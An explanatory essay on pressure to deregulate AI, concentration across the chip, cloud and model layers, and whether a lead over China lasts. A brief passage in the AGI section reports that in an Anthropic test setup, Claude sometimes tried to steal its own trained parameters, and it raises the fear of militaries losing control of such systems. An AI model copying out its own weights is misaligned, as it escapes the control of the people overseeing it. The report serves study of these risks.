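# Pressure to deregulate AI and the risk that a few states or firms dominate

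## What is being deregulated, and who could come to dominate

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and court doctrines that govern how companies and governments build, sell and use AI systems. Both regulation and opposition to it grew after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Deregulation pressure is political, commercial or international pressure to repeal, delay, weaken or forgo rules on AI. Governments and companies that favor lighter rules argue that regulation slows innovation and helps rival countries pull ahead. Critics of deregulation fear concentration of power, in which a few people, firms or governments can decide matters for many without effective checks. Many supporters of deregulation fear the same thing but expect regulation to cause it, because they think complicated rules protect the largest firms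 from newcomers.

The dispute combines three questions that can have different answers: whether rules slow development, whether a technological lead lasts, and who gains when a government loosens the rules. For example, a safety test might delay every developer by months, but repealing it might still not help small firms.

### The forms deregulation takes

The plainest form of deregulation is repeal. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had prompted dozens of regulatory actions and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Neil Chilson welcomed the repeal in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), his testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee. Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, argued that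 the order would have drawn the biggest companies into setting soft standards at the expense of smaller ones.

A government can also keep a rule but delay when it takes effect, as the European Union has done with parts of its AI Act. Another route, in the United States, is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Chilson counted more than nine hundred AI bills in state legislatures in early 2025 and asked Congress to override the restrictive ones. Preemption loosens the rules only where the federal standard is weaker than the state laws it replaces, or where Congress sets no standard.

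The remaining forms of deregulation are harder to detect. Under non-enforcement, an agency keeps a rule on the books but brings no cases, so an outsider can't tell from the text of the law that anything has changed. A legislature may also decide not to pass new laws. Chilson advised Congress both to remove old barriers and to resist adding new ones. A count of repealed laws would miss most of the effect of such advice.

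### The rules at stake

Safety tests and disclosure duties fall mainly on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These requirements take time and money, but they can also help a market work. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Kevin Frazier (2026) lists California's SB 53, which makes AI developers publish certain safety information, among the things that let customers compare products. Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas and a senior fellow at Chilson's institute, is otherwise wary of heavy regulation.

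Liability rules decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. Chilson wants Congress to limit developers' liability when a third party misuses their model. This would make entering the market less risky, but would leave more of the loss with victims or the businesses that deploy the model. Restrictions on particular uses of AI are narrower than liability rules. Frazier cites proposed bans on driverless cars, as well as outdated privacy laws that could hold back a wearable patch that predicts when outdoor workers will overheat.

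Competition law affects concentration directly. Relaxing merger rules permits more concentration, while relaxing a safety test changes a firm's costs and has a disputed effect on market structure. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition and consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to disclose details of their AI investments and alliances. Export controls restrict which foreign buyers may have advanced chips. Politicians who want fewer rules at home to beat China often want stricter export controls. A person can therefore consistently support deregulation in four of these areas and oppose it in the other two.

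### Market dominance and political dominance

A firm has market dominance when it can set prices and terms without losing much business to rivals. One state or firm, or a very small group of them, has unilateral dominance when it can impose its will on others without their consent. Unilateral dominance may be political, as when a group can override elections and courts, or military, as when a state can disarm or coerce its rivals.

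A company can dominate a market for decades without gaining the power to govern. Frazier gives the example of Western Union, which absorbed its competitors in the American telegraph business. In the early 1880s, sending ten words cost thirty-eight cents in the United States, while sending twenty words cost twenty-five cents in England. Regulators mostly failed to change this, and the situation improved only when a new communications technology arrived. Americans paid too much for poor service, but Western Union never came close to governing them. To do so, a company would have to control something the government cannot do without, and the government would have to be unable to tax, sue, break up or seize the company. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, still needs U.S. government licenses to sell its most advanced ones in China.

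Some concentrations of power are mild and fall well short of dominance. For example, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) recounts how railroad companies replaced the many local times of North America with four time zones on November 18, 1883. Private firms had made a decision for millions of people, and Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918.

Unilateral dominance also does not require a dominant firm. A state could gain a decisive military advantage by buying from several competing suppliers, and a company with a modest share of sales could in principle hold an unreleased model far stronger than anything on the market. Money is the more likely link between market dominance and unilateral dominance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence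 they would bring. He also told an interviewer that power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Because Amodei runs one of the companies involved, his admission is better evidence that power has concentrated than of how to remedy it.

### The AI supply chain

An AI product depends on several layers of industry, usually divided into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Chilson gives the example of a smartphone app that sends its requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which runs on Microsoft's cloud service, which runs on Nvidia hardware. Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, links these layers.

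**Chips.** Nvidia has about 90 percent of the market for AI accelerators, the chips specialized for AI work, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. In its third fiscal quarter of 2027, which ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Margins that high are a common sign of pricing power, but they also attract competitors. The Huxiu article reports that about 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs.

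Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a much lower figure, with Nvidia chips providing just over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. The gap probably exists because Google and Amazon design chips and install many of them in their own data centers, so those chips add to the world's compute without being sold on the open market. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Nvidia therefore faces serious competition, but much of it comes from other giant companies, which Huxiu notes still spend most of their chip budgets on Nvidia products.

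**Cloud.** Most companies rent computing power instead of buying it. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 percent in a year, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon held 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Their combined share rose from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025, according to *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025), but has since fallen back to about 61. Amazon's share fell three percentage points in a year, and SpaceX (which bought the AI developer xAI) and Anthropic entered the top ten. Synergy's chief analyst expects that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that some consolidation will follow.

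Those figures cover all cloud computing. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated and has moved the other way. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data miss some chips and convert different designs into a common unit that only roughly tracks real performance, but a rise of eight points in under two years is hard to attribute to measurement error alone. Whether the market appears to be loosening or tightening therefore depends on whether one looks at cloud revenue or chip ownership.

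**Models.** A handful of laboratories in the United States and China dominate the development of frontier models, with the Chinese ones some months behind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers had in use in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval | Whose hardware |
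|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Largely its own |

The table is a rough guide to the quality of each lab's models, because a lab can use compute well or badly. There is real rivalry within the group, as the largest user has less than three times the compute of the smallest. The gap between the group and everyone else is much larger. OpenAI's capacity grew about seventeenfold between late 2023 and late 2025, so a newcomer that matched its capacity at the start of that period would have had about 6 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on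 compute in 2026 alone.

Chilson is more optimistic about the model layer and reports that eleven developers reached the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, during 2024. The count Chilson cites covers models trained with a comparable amount of compute, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of what the models could do. It also measures how quickly others reach the previous year's frontier, which is little evidence of who holds the current one.

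Many companies compete in AI applications. Chilson cites a 2024 industry map of 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the year before, and a 7 percent market share for Accenture, the leading firm in generative AI services. The exception is consumer chatbots, where the company that makes the model also sells the application. Frazier puts OpenAI's share of consumer AI services in January 2026 at about 60 percent.

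Market shares within each layer understate the reach of a company like Google, which designs chips, rents out cloud capacity, trains frontier models and sells applications. Chilson is more hopeful about these links between layers, because when one layer lacks competition, firms in the next have a reason to invest there, as OpenAI has done by developing its own chip. Entry is expensive either way. Capital spending on AI, which covers chips, data centers and other lasting equipment, is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Most of the world's AI compute probably still lies outside the top laboratories, so challengers can rent some of it, but Epoch AI thinks those laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

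### Two opposed chains of reasoning

The argument that fewer rules disperse power begins with the cost of compliance. A startup needs lawyers and audits much as a large firm does but has far less revenue to pay for them, so each new rule burdens the startup more. Chilson adds the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory that established firms use their political influence to shape regulation until it keeps rivals out. This is regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator serves the firms it ought to govern. If the rules were removed, the argument goes, more firms would enter. Some would release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and companies that could never afford to train a frontier model could build on those. Prices would fall, models would no longer be scarce, and profits would shift to the many businesses that adapt them to particular uses.

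Frazier argues that progress slows when courts and regulators treat new risks as worse than familiar ones, because developers then keep to established designs, even where an untried design might be safer. On this view, lighter rules would let developers experiment, and a country that allowed this would have a faster and more open industry than its rivals.

The opposing argument also begins with a fixed cost, that of developing the model. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) explains in *AI and the Economy* that an AI system is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, and tends to improve with data and use. A firm that gets ahead can therefore spread its costs over more customers and put more money into the next model. Safety tests and disclosure duties slow that firm and its competitors. Without them, the leaders grow faster, and each competitor loosens its own standards because it expects the others to do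 so, a race to the bottom that few firms survive. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, whom Frazier quotes, sees OpenAI and a few others building an economy in which the same companies own the infrastructure, the technology and its applications.

On this view, the public has by that stage given up the rules that could have restrained the winners, and the winners have the money to keep those rules from coming back. In the last step, market dominance could become unilateral dominance. This step depends on a durable lead, a technological advantage large enough that rivals cannot catch up before its holder has turned it into lasting power.

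Both arguments depend on facts that vary across the layers of the AI industry. Lighter rules would bring in new frontier developers only if compliance were a serious obstacle compared with a compute bill in the tens of billions of dollars. Compliance is much more likely to be a serious obstacle for a ten-person company selling an application. The opposing argument depends on leads lasting, and some do not, as Amazon's falling share of the cloud market shows. Both arguments could also be right, since lighter rules could spread power among application makers while chips, cloud and frontier models remain concentrated.

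Frazier accepts much of each argument. Frazier writes that the industry will tend toward concentration as long as success depends on scale, but that heavy regulation could also protect incumbents from competition, as it has in the pharmaceutical industry. Frazier proposes that governments open up public datasets, support shared basic research and build public computing clusters that startups and researchers can afford. Frazier concedes that having more laboratories at the frontier may make it more likely that someone loses control of a model or steals one.

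## The claim that safety rules cost a country the race

Since about 2022, politicians and AI companies have argued that safety rules could make the United States lose its lead in AI and leave China in charge of the technology. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri calls this view the Regulation Sacrifice. Its proponents say a country should give up AI oversight to win the race, and can write the rules afterwards from a position of strength. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that this is a bad trade even for someone who cares only about national security.

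People who make the argument accept that AI could let one country dominate the others, and they want that country to be theirs.

### What the advocates propose

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told heads of state and executives that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He hoped the summit's discussions would have a "deregulatory flavor" (Dmitracova, *Excessive regulation could ‘kill’ AI industry*). *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military, surveillance and propaganda purposes (quoted in Abiri).

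Senator Ted Cruz made a fuller case at a May 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He argued that America has to beat China because the leading country in AI will shape the global order of this century. His main evidence was a comparison with Europe. He said that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He added that European firms attract 6 percent of the world's funding for AI startups, a tenth of what American companies get. After the hearing, he told an interviewer that the winner "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

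The Trump administration made this reasoning official in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the plan's epigraph, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative (reproduced in Goodwin, 2025). The *2025 AI Action Plan*, archived by AGORA (2025), calls for the White House budget office to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also calls for agencies to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI funding, and for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations in case they rest on theories of liability that burden AI innovation.

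Companies had asked for similar changes that March, when the White House received more than 8,700 submissions on the plan. TechTarget reported that Google wanted federal law to displace "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and argued that state rules could weaken national security. In a public summary of its proposals, OpenAI described autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" as threats to people's freedom to use AI.

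Critics point out that the companies making this argument stand to gain from it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later the company was lobbying against a California safety bill. The companies' interest doesn't make their argument wrong, however, and it should still be judged on its merits.

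Most of these advocates accept some rules. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous", but answered "No" when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. Schatz replied that nobody on the Democratic side was proposing prior approval of that kind. The Action Plan includes research into why models behave as they do and how to control them. The dispute is mainly about rules that make developers wait or spend heavily before releasing a product.

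### Abiri's three premises

Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three premises are all true. The first is that a burst of extra speed can produce a lasting lead. The second, slightly confusingly called "low drag", is that rules now slow developers enough that removing them would speed up development significantly. The third, a net security gain, is that being first protects a country more than hasty, lightly supervised deployment endangers it.

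Abiri rejects the first premise mainly because the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to under 2 percent by early 2025. The other two premises depend less on how fast China is progressing, and the evidence for them comes from a wider range of fields.

### Do AI rules slow development?

A safety rule can raise a developer's expenses or delay its work. For frontier developers, the added expense is minor compared with what they spend on compute. A delay is harder to make up, because a rival can keep working while the developer waits.

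The best-documented delay from an AI rule happened in China. Abiri, drawing on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. The leading countries in AI are only months apart, so the case supports Altman's fear of prior approval. It also contradicts the common claim that Chinese developers face no such obstacles.

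The delays then got shorter. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the new rules took effect, and most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. Baidu probably waited longer because it applied early, while officials were still working out what to ask for. The rules covered only products for the public, so a company could keep training its next model while it waited. A company loses customers and feedback when a release is delayed, but it loses much less research time than it would under a ban on training.

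US drug regulation followed a similar course. The median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade after a further reform in 2012. Abiri concludes that fixed deadlines and a well-funded regulator make oversight faster. That seems right, but a ten-month wait would still ruin a company whose product is out of date within a year.

Abiri goes further, arguing that good rules often speed up innovation. Much of the evidence comes from outside AI. Britain's financial regulator runs a regulatory sandbox, where firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to authorization by 40 percent compared with the usual process, and participating firms raised 15 percent more funding, though the firms admitted may have been more promising from the start. The results also suggest that the usual process was slow, as advocates of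 deregulation believe. Cruz has proposed a sandbox for AI too.

A more relevant example is IBM, which reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut by 58 percent the time it needed to clear outside data for use. But IBM adopted those standards voluntarily, and companies don't need a law to make them do something that saves them time. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but that survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI.

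The most developed theory behind Abiri's claim is the Porter hypothesis, from environmental economics. The economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that a well-designed environmental standard can push firms into innovations that partly or more than fully offset the cost of compliance. For example, a factory that has to cut its emissions may discover that it was wasting fuel. The hypothesis has a weak version, in which regulation produces more innovation of some kind, and a strong version, in which the regulated firms become more competitive than they would have been without the rule.

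The weak version has more support. Abiri cites a 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues that called the link between stricter regulation and more innovation "fairly well established". A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that regulation can lead firms to innovate in cleaner technologies, and that its effects on competitiveness are generally small. Small effects undermine the low-drag premise, because a rule that barely affects competitiveness won't lose a country the race. But they don't support Abiri's stronger claim that firms don't have to give up anything.

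The comparison with AI is also loose. Environmental rules produce innovation in the direction the regulator chooses, as when California's zero-emission mandate encouraged electric cars. By analogy, AI safety rules should produce better safety methods, which may or may not make a model more capable. They could well make it more useful to an army. The Action Plan concedes that officials find advanced AI hard to use in defense because they can't predict what it will do.

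Financial regulation is the best counterexample. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, by one estimate that Abiri cites. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. The law was aimed at the largest banks but burdened their small competitors most, which supports the argument that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. The case does not show that an AI law would slow the leaders.

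Cruz's comparison with Europe is weaker evidence than it looks. The American and European economies began to diverge in the 1990s, long before the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Cruz also credited part of the American advantage to shale oil and gas, which have little to do with software rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor whom Abiri cites, attributes most of the technology gap to Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. Bradford accepts that European privacy law has been costly, especially for smaller firms.

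The executives at Cruz's hearing were more worried about buildings and electricity. Senator Tim Sheehy asked each of the four to say in five words what they needed from the government. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, began with "More electricians", and Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, wanted it to be easier "to build large things". None of them asked for the repeal of an AI safety rule. Smith estimated that the country would need half a million new electricians over a decade, and said Microsoft had 872 permit applications in more than forty countries. OpenAI (2025) described state-by-state energy procedures as one of the biggest barriers to AI infrastructure.

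Regulation slows American AI, but much of the delay that companies describe comes from construction and energy permits. A government could speed up development by reforming those permits without changing safety tests. The claim that safety rules themselves slow companies down is plausible when a regulator must approve a model in advance, but much less plausible when a company only has to publish information.

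### Does being first make a country safer?

Advocates think of AI as earlier strategists thought of military strength. If one side is clearly stronger, the other has no reason to attack, and AI could give the leader better intelligence, cyber weapons and military planning. Abiri concedes that sacrificing safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or achieve breakthroughs in defense. He then tests the idea over three periods that Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out in Senate testimony in July 2023.

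The main danger in the first year or so is what Abiri calls machine-scale subversion, the use of cheap AI for deception and cyberattacks. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed share prices down. Abiri recommends labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show people, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. Labels won't stop a foreign propagandist who uses a model that doesn't add them. But adding them takes a frontier developer almost no time, so dropping them would not help anyone win a race. Smith, who opposed prior approval at the hearing, supported labels.

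Amodei warned that within two to three years AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a biological attack. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found that language models make this easier by giving instructions and troubleshooting advice at every step. One remedy is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which is work for DNA manufacturers and takes no time from AI developers. Another is to test models before release, which does take developers' time. Testing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw one after people have downloaded it. The Action Plan also includes biosecurity measures, according to AGORA's summary, so it evidently doesn't rely on speed alone to protect the country from biological attack.

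The long-term concern, beyond three years, is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at planning, reasoning and other strategically important tasks. Abiri fears that a military might put such a system in charge of its cyber defenses or nuclear deterrent and be unable to regain control. Laboratory tests have shown early signs of this problem. In an artificial setup built by Anthropic's researchers, the company's model Claude sometimes tried to steal its own trained parameters.

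One reply from advocates about this period is that democracies should reach AGI first, so that it reflects their values. Abiri answers that a rival could simply steal the model, and that hurried developers make theft easier. Another reply is that researchers must work with the most advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. Abiri points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on graded safety precautions for recombinant DNA research and continued their work.

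The remaining reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that a self-improving AI could make a small lead permanent, while any safety discoveries spread to everyone. Abiri responds with the history of arms treaties, such as the ban on chemical weapons. But that history is a poor guide to AI, because AI might design better versions of itself and chemical weapons cannot.

The three years after Amodei's testimony ended in July 2026, so by his scheme the long-term period has begun. Winning the race first and fixing problems later was easier to defend when the most dangerous systems were years away. The United States has meanwhile kept its lead of some months over China but has not come close to dominance.

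A weakness in Abiri's case is that if AI capabilities spread between countries within months, a safety rule that binds only one country is worth little, just as a lead is. A dangerous capability that American developers hold back will soon be available from somebody else. Abiri proposes international coordination, but the article describes governments that refuse binding limits. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, for example, governments made no firm commitment except to meet again.

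### A rule that costs one month in twelve

Suppose an American developer has a six-month lead over a Chinese rival, and a safety rule delays the American developer's work by one month. The effect on this lead depends on whether the delay happens once or every year, and on whether the rival faces a similar rule.

| Rule | Lead after one year | Lead after three years | Lead after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
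| No rule | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| One month lost once | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| One month lost every year | 5 months | 3 months | None |
| One month lost every year by both | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The third row is the case advocates have in mind, and it assumes that the rival advances independently. If the rival mostly copies what the leader publishes or releases, slowing the leader also slows the rival, so the lead shrinks by less.

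The value of the lost month depends on how long a lead a country needs to turn better AI into lasting power. If it needs twelve months, neither five nor six is enough, and dropping the rule gains nothing decisive. If it needs five and a half, dropping the rule would give it a long enough lead. The extra month is valuable only near such a threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is.

Because of this uncertainty, it makes sense to compare chances. Dropping the rule is worthwhile if

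*increase in the chance of winning × value of winning > increase in the chance of disaster × cost of disaster.*

Suppose the rule lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good. Dropping the rule is then worthwhile only if the extra month raises the chance of winning by more than one point. If a disaster would be ten times as bad, the month must raise the chance by more than ten points. A rule is easier to give up if it prevents fewer disasters, perhaps because most of the danger comes from developers abroad.

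The value of winning should include the value of not losing, since losing is what worries Cruz most. But a one-month Chinese lead would be a serious threat only if China could do something decisive in that month. People who believe it could should also expect a slight American lead to be decisive, and should worry about which Americans would hold that power.

### Whether small delays compound

Advocates reply that an example with a single month understates the damage. If capabilities double every six months, as some in the industry believe, a one-month delay leaves a developer about 11 percent less capable than it would otherwise have been. A developer that loses a month every year would be 29 percent less capable after three years and half as capable after six. Six rules that each caused a one-month delay would together set a developer back half a year. Intrator told the Senate Commerce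 Committee that a patchwork of regulations would cause friction.

The arithmetic is correct for losses that recur, but compounding is less of a threat after a single delay. Even if AI helps to build better AI, a developer that pauses for one month reaches every later milestone one month late. The lag stays at one month, though the difference in capability it represents can grow. If progress became extremely fast, systems one month apart could differ greatly, and even a short delay could be dangerous.

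A delay also matters more when a rival uses it to take something the late developer can't easily win back. Smith made this argument at the hearing. About 78 percent of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and Smith expects the race to go to the country whose technology they adopt. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, used subsidies to sell its network equipment across the developing world and became hard to replace. A few months could matter a great deal in such a contest.

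But Smith also told the senators that other countries will use American AI only if they can trust it. A foreign hospital or ministry choosing a supplier for the next decade may care more about whether somebody has tested the system than about whether it arrived a month sooner.

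## How long a lead lasts: the United States, China and chip controls

A lead in AI is worth the loss of safety rules only if it lasts long enough for a country to use it. Abiri thinks it doesn't last that long. The main evidence is the 2025 edition of the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 9.3 percent in January 2024 and 1.7 percent in February 2025. Those figures are nearly two years old. Most newer ones also show a small gap, but they measure different things. AI has also since begun to speed up AI research, which could change how long a lead lasts.

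### What the measurements show

The most quoted comparison of American and Chinese models comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and a model from the Chinese company ByteDance had 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026).

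News stories turned the 39-point difference into a gap of 2.7 percent, which means little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. It works like the ratings of chess players, where only the difference between two scores matters. If two models are *d* points apart, the stronger one should win a share of the votes equal to

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).*

A 300-point lead gives the stronger model about 85 percent of the votes. By March 2026 the American model led by 39 points, which gives it about 56 percent. But people who ask everyday questions may not notice which model is better at a week of research or at breaking into a network.

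Other comparisons use tests with right answers. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) describes the performance gap between the US and China that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, tracks. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, combines many benchmarks into one index. In October 2026, it ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, fourth in the world (박, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, 2026).

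Government testers in the United States and Britain examined Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their benchmarks measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the overall scores. The British testers, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also estimate how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

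| Measure | Earlier gap | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | Over 300 points, May 2023 | 39 points, March 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 10–15 percent on average over the previous year | 6 percent, June 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index | | 3 points, October 2026 |
| US–UK cyber test of Kimi K3 | | 32.2 percent against a US average of 76.2, July 2026 |
| AISI's open-weight lag on cyber tasks | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, July 2026 |

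The cyber test is the outlier, because Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models in the same summer that Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record-low gap. A country worried about military advantage should probably give that test more weight than a popularity vote. But the result was soon out of date. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and AISI found that it performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

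AISI's estimate in months is the most useful of these figures for judging whether a lead is durable, because a leader needs time to act. The lag of four to seven months, which AISI thinks has broadly held since July, is real but short. An army takes years to adopt a new weapon, and few governments could turn half a year's advantage in software into lasting control.

All of these figures compare released models. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap could be larger than these figures show.

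### How a lead wears away

Ten years ago, an American laboratory that found a better way to train models would probably have published the method, and rivals could have copied it within weeks. Developers now publish much less. They released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made only four fully open-source, according to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index.

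Even if a company keeps its code secret, a researcher who leaves for a competitor remembers which experiments failed, and this can save the new employer months. The United States used to gain from such moves. But crypto.news, citing the same index, reports that the number of AI researchers entering the country has fallen by 89 percent over seven years and by 80 percent in the past year. The index attributes the decline partly to new restrictions on skilled-worker visas. A government that repeals AI rules to speed up development undermines that goal if it also turns researchers away.

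The laboratory then sells access to its new model, which gives rivals another route to catching up, called distillation. A rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It never sees the original's parameters or training data, and it pays only a small part of what the discovery cost. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese AI that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models this way, and that American firms are also helping to supply training data. The committee wants to penalize the practice and has a political interest in describing Chinese progress as borrowed, and part of its evidence is in a classified annex. Still, distillation is a good explanation for a rival that stays a few months behind, because the rival can start imitating a model only once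 it has access to it.

Open weights spread capabilities faster than any other route. Because the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, open weights do more to spread Chinese discoveries to the rest of the world than to spread American discoveries to China. Open Chinese models also spread whatever abilities they have absorbed from American ones.

Falling costs also shorten a lead. The price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, according to research that Stewart (2026) summarizes in *The Epoch Brief*. Hundreds of companies can afford a capability this year that only a few could afford last year, even if none of them learned anything from the leader.

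These routes help a follower get close to the leader, but they help it much less in overtaking. They support Abiri's claim that a burst of speed won't produce lasting dominance, but not the idea that leads are worthless, since the United States has stayed some months ahead for years.

### How a lead can grow

Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States, against $12.4 billion in China, according to crypto.news, which also counts 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. The investment figures leave out state funding, which is important in China, but at 23 to 1 the United States would still be far ahead after a large correction. The extra money has bought strikingly little advantage in measured performance. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts say that American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese ones aim for efficiency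 and may give up some performance to get it.

Money and chips would matter more if AI could do AI research. A leader's models would then help build better models, which would help even more with the generation after that. A follower without enough computing power could fall further behind each year.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, looked for this effect inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

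METR estimates that capability scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

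METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training at the laboratory, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

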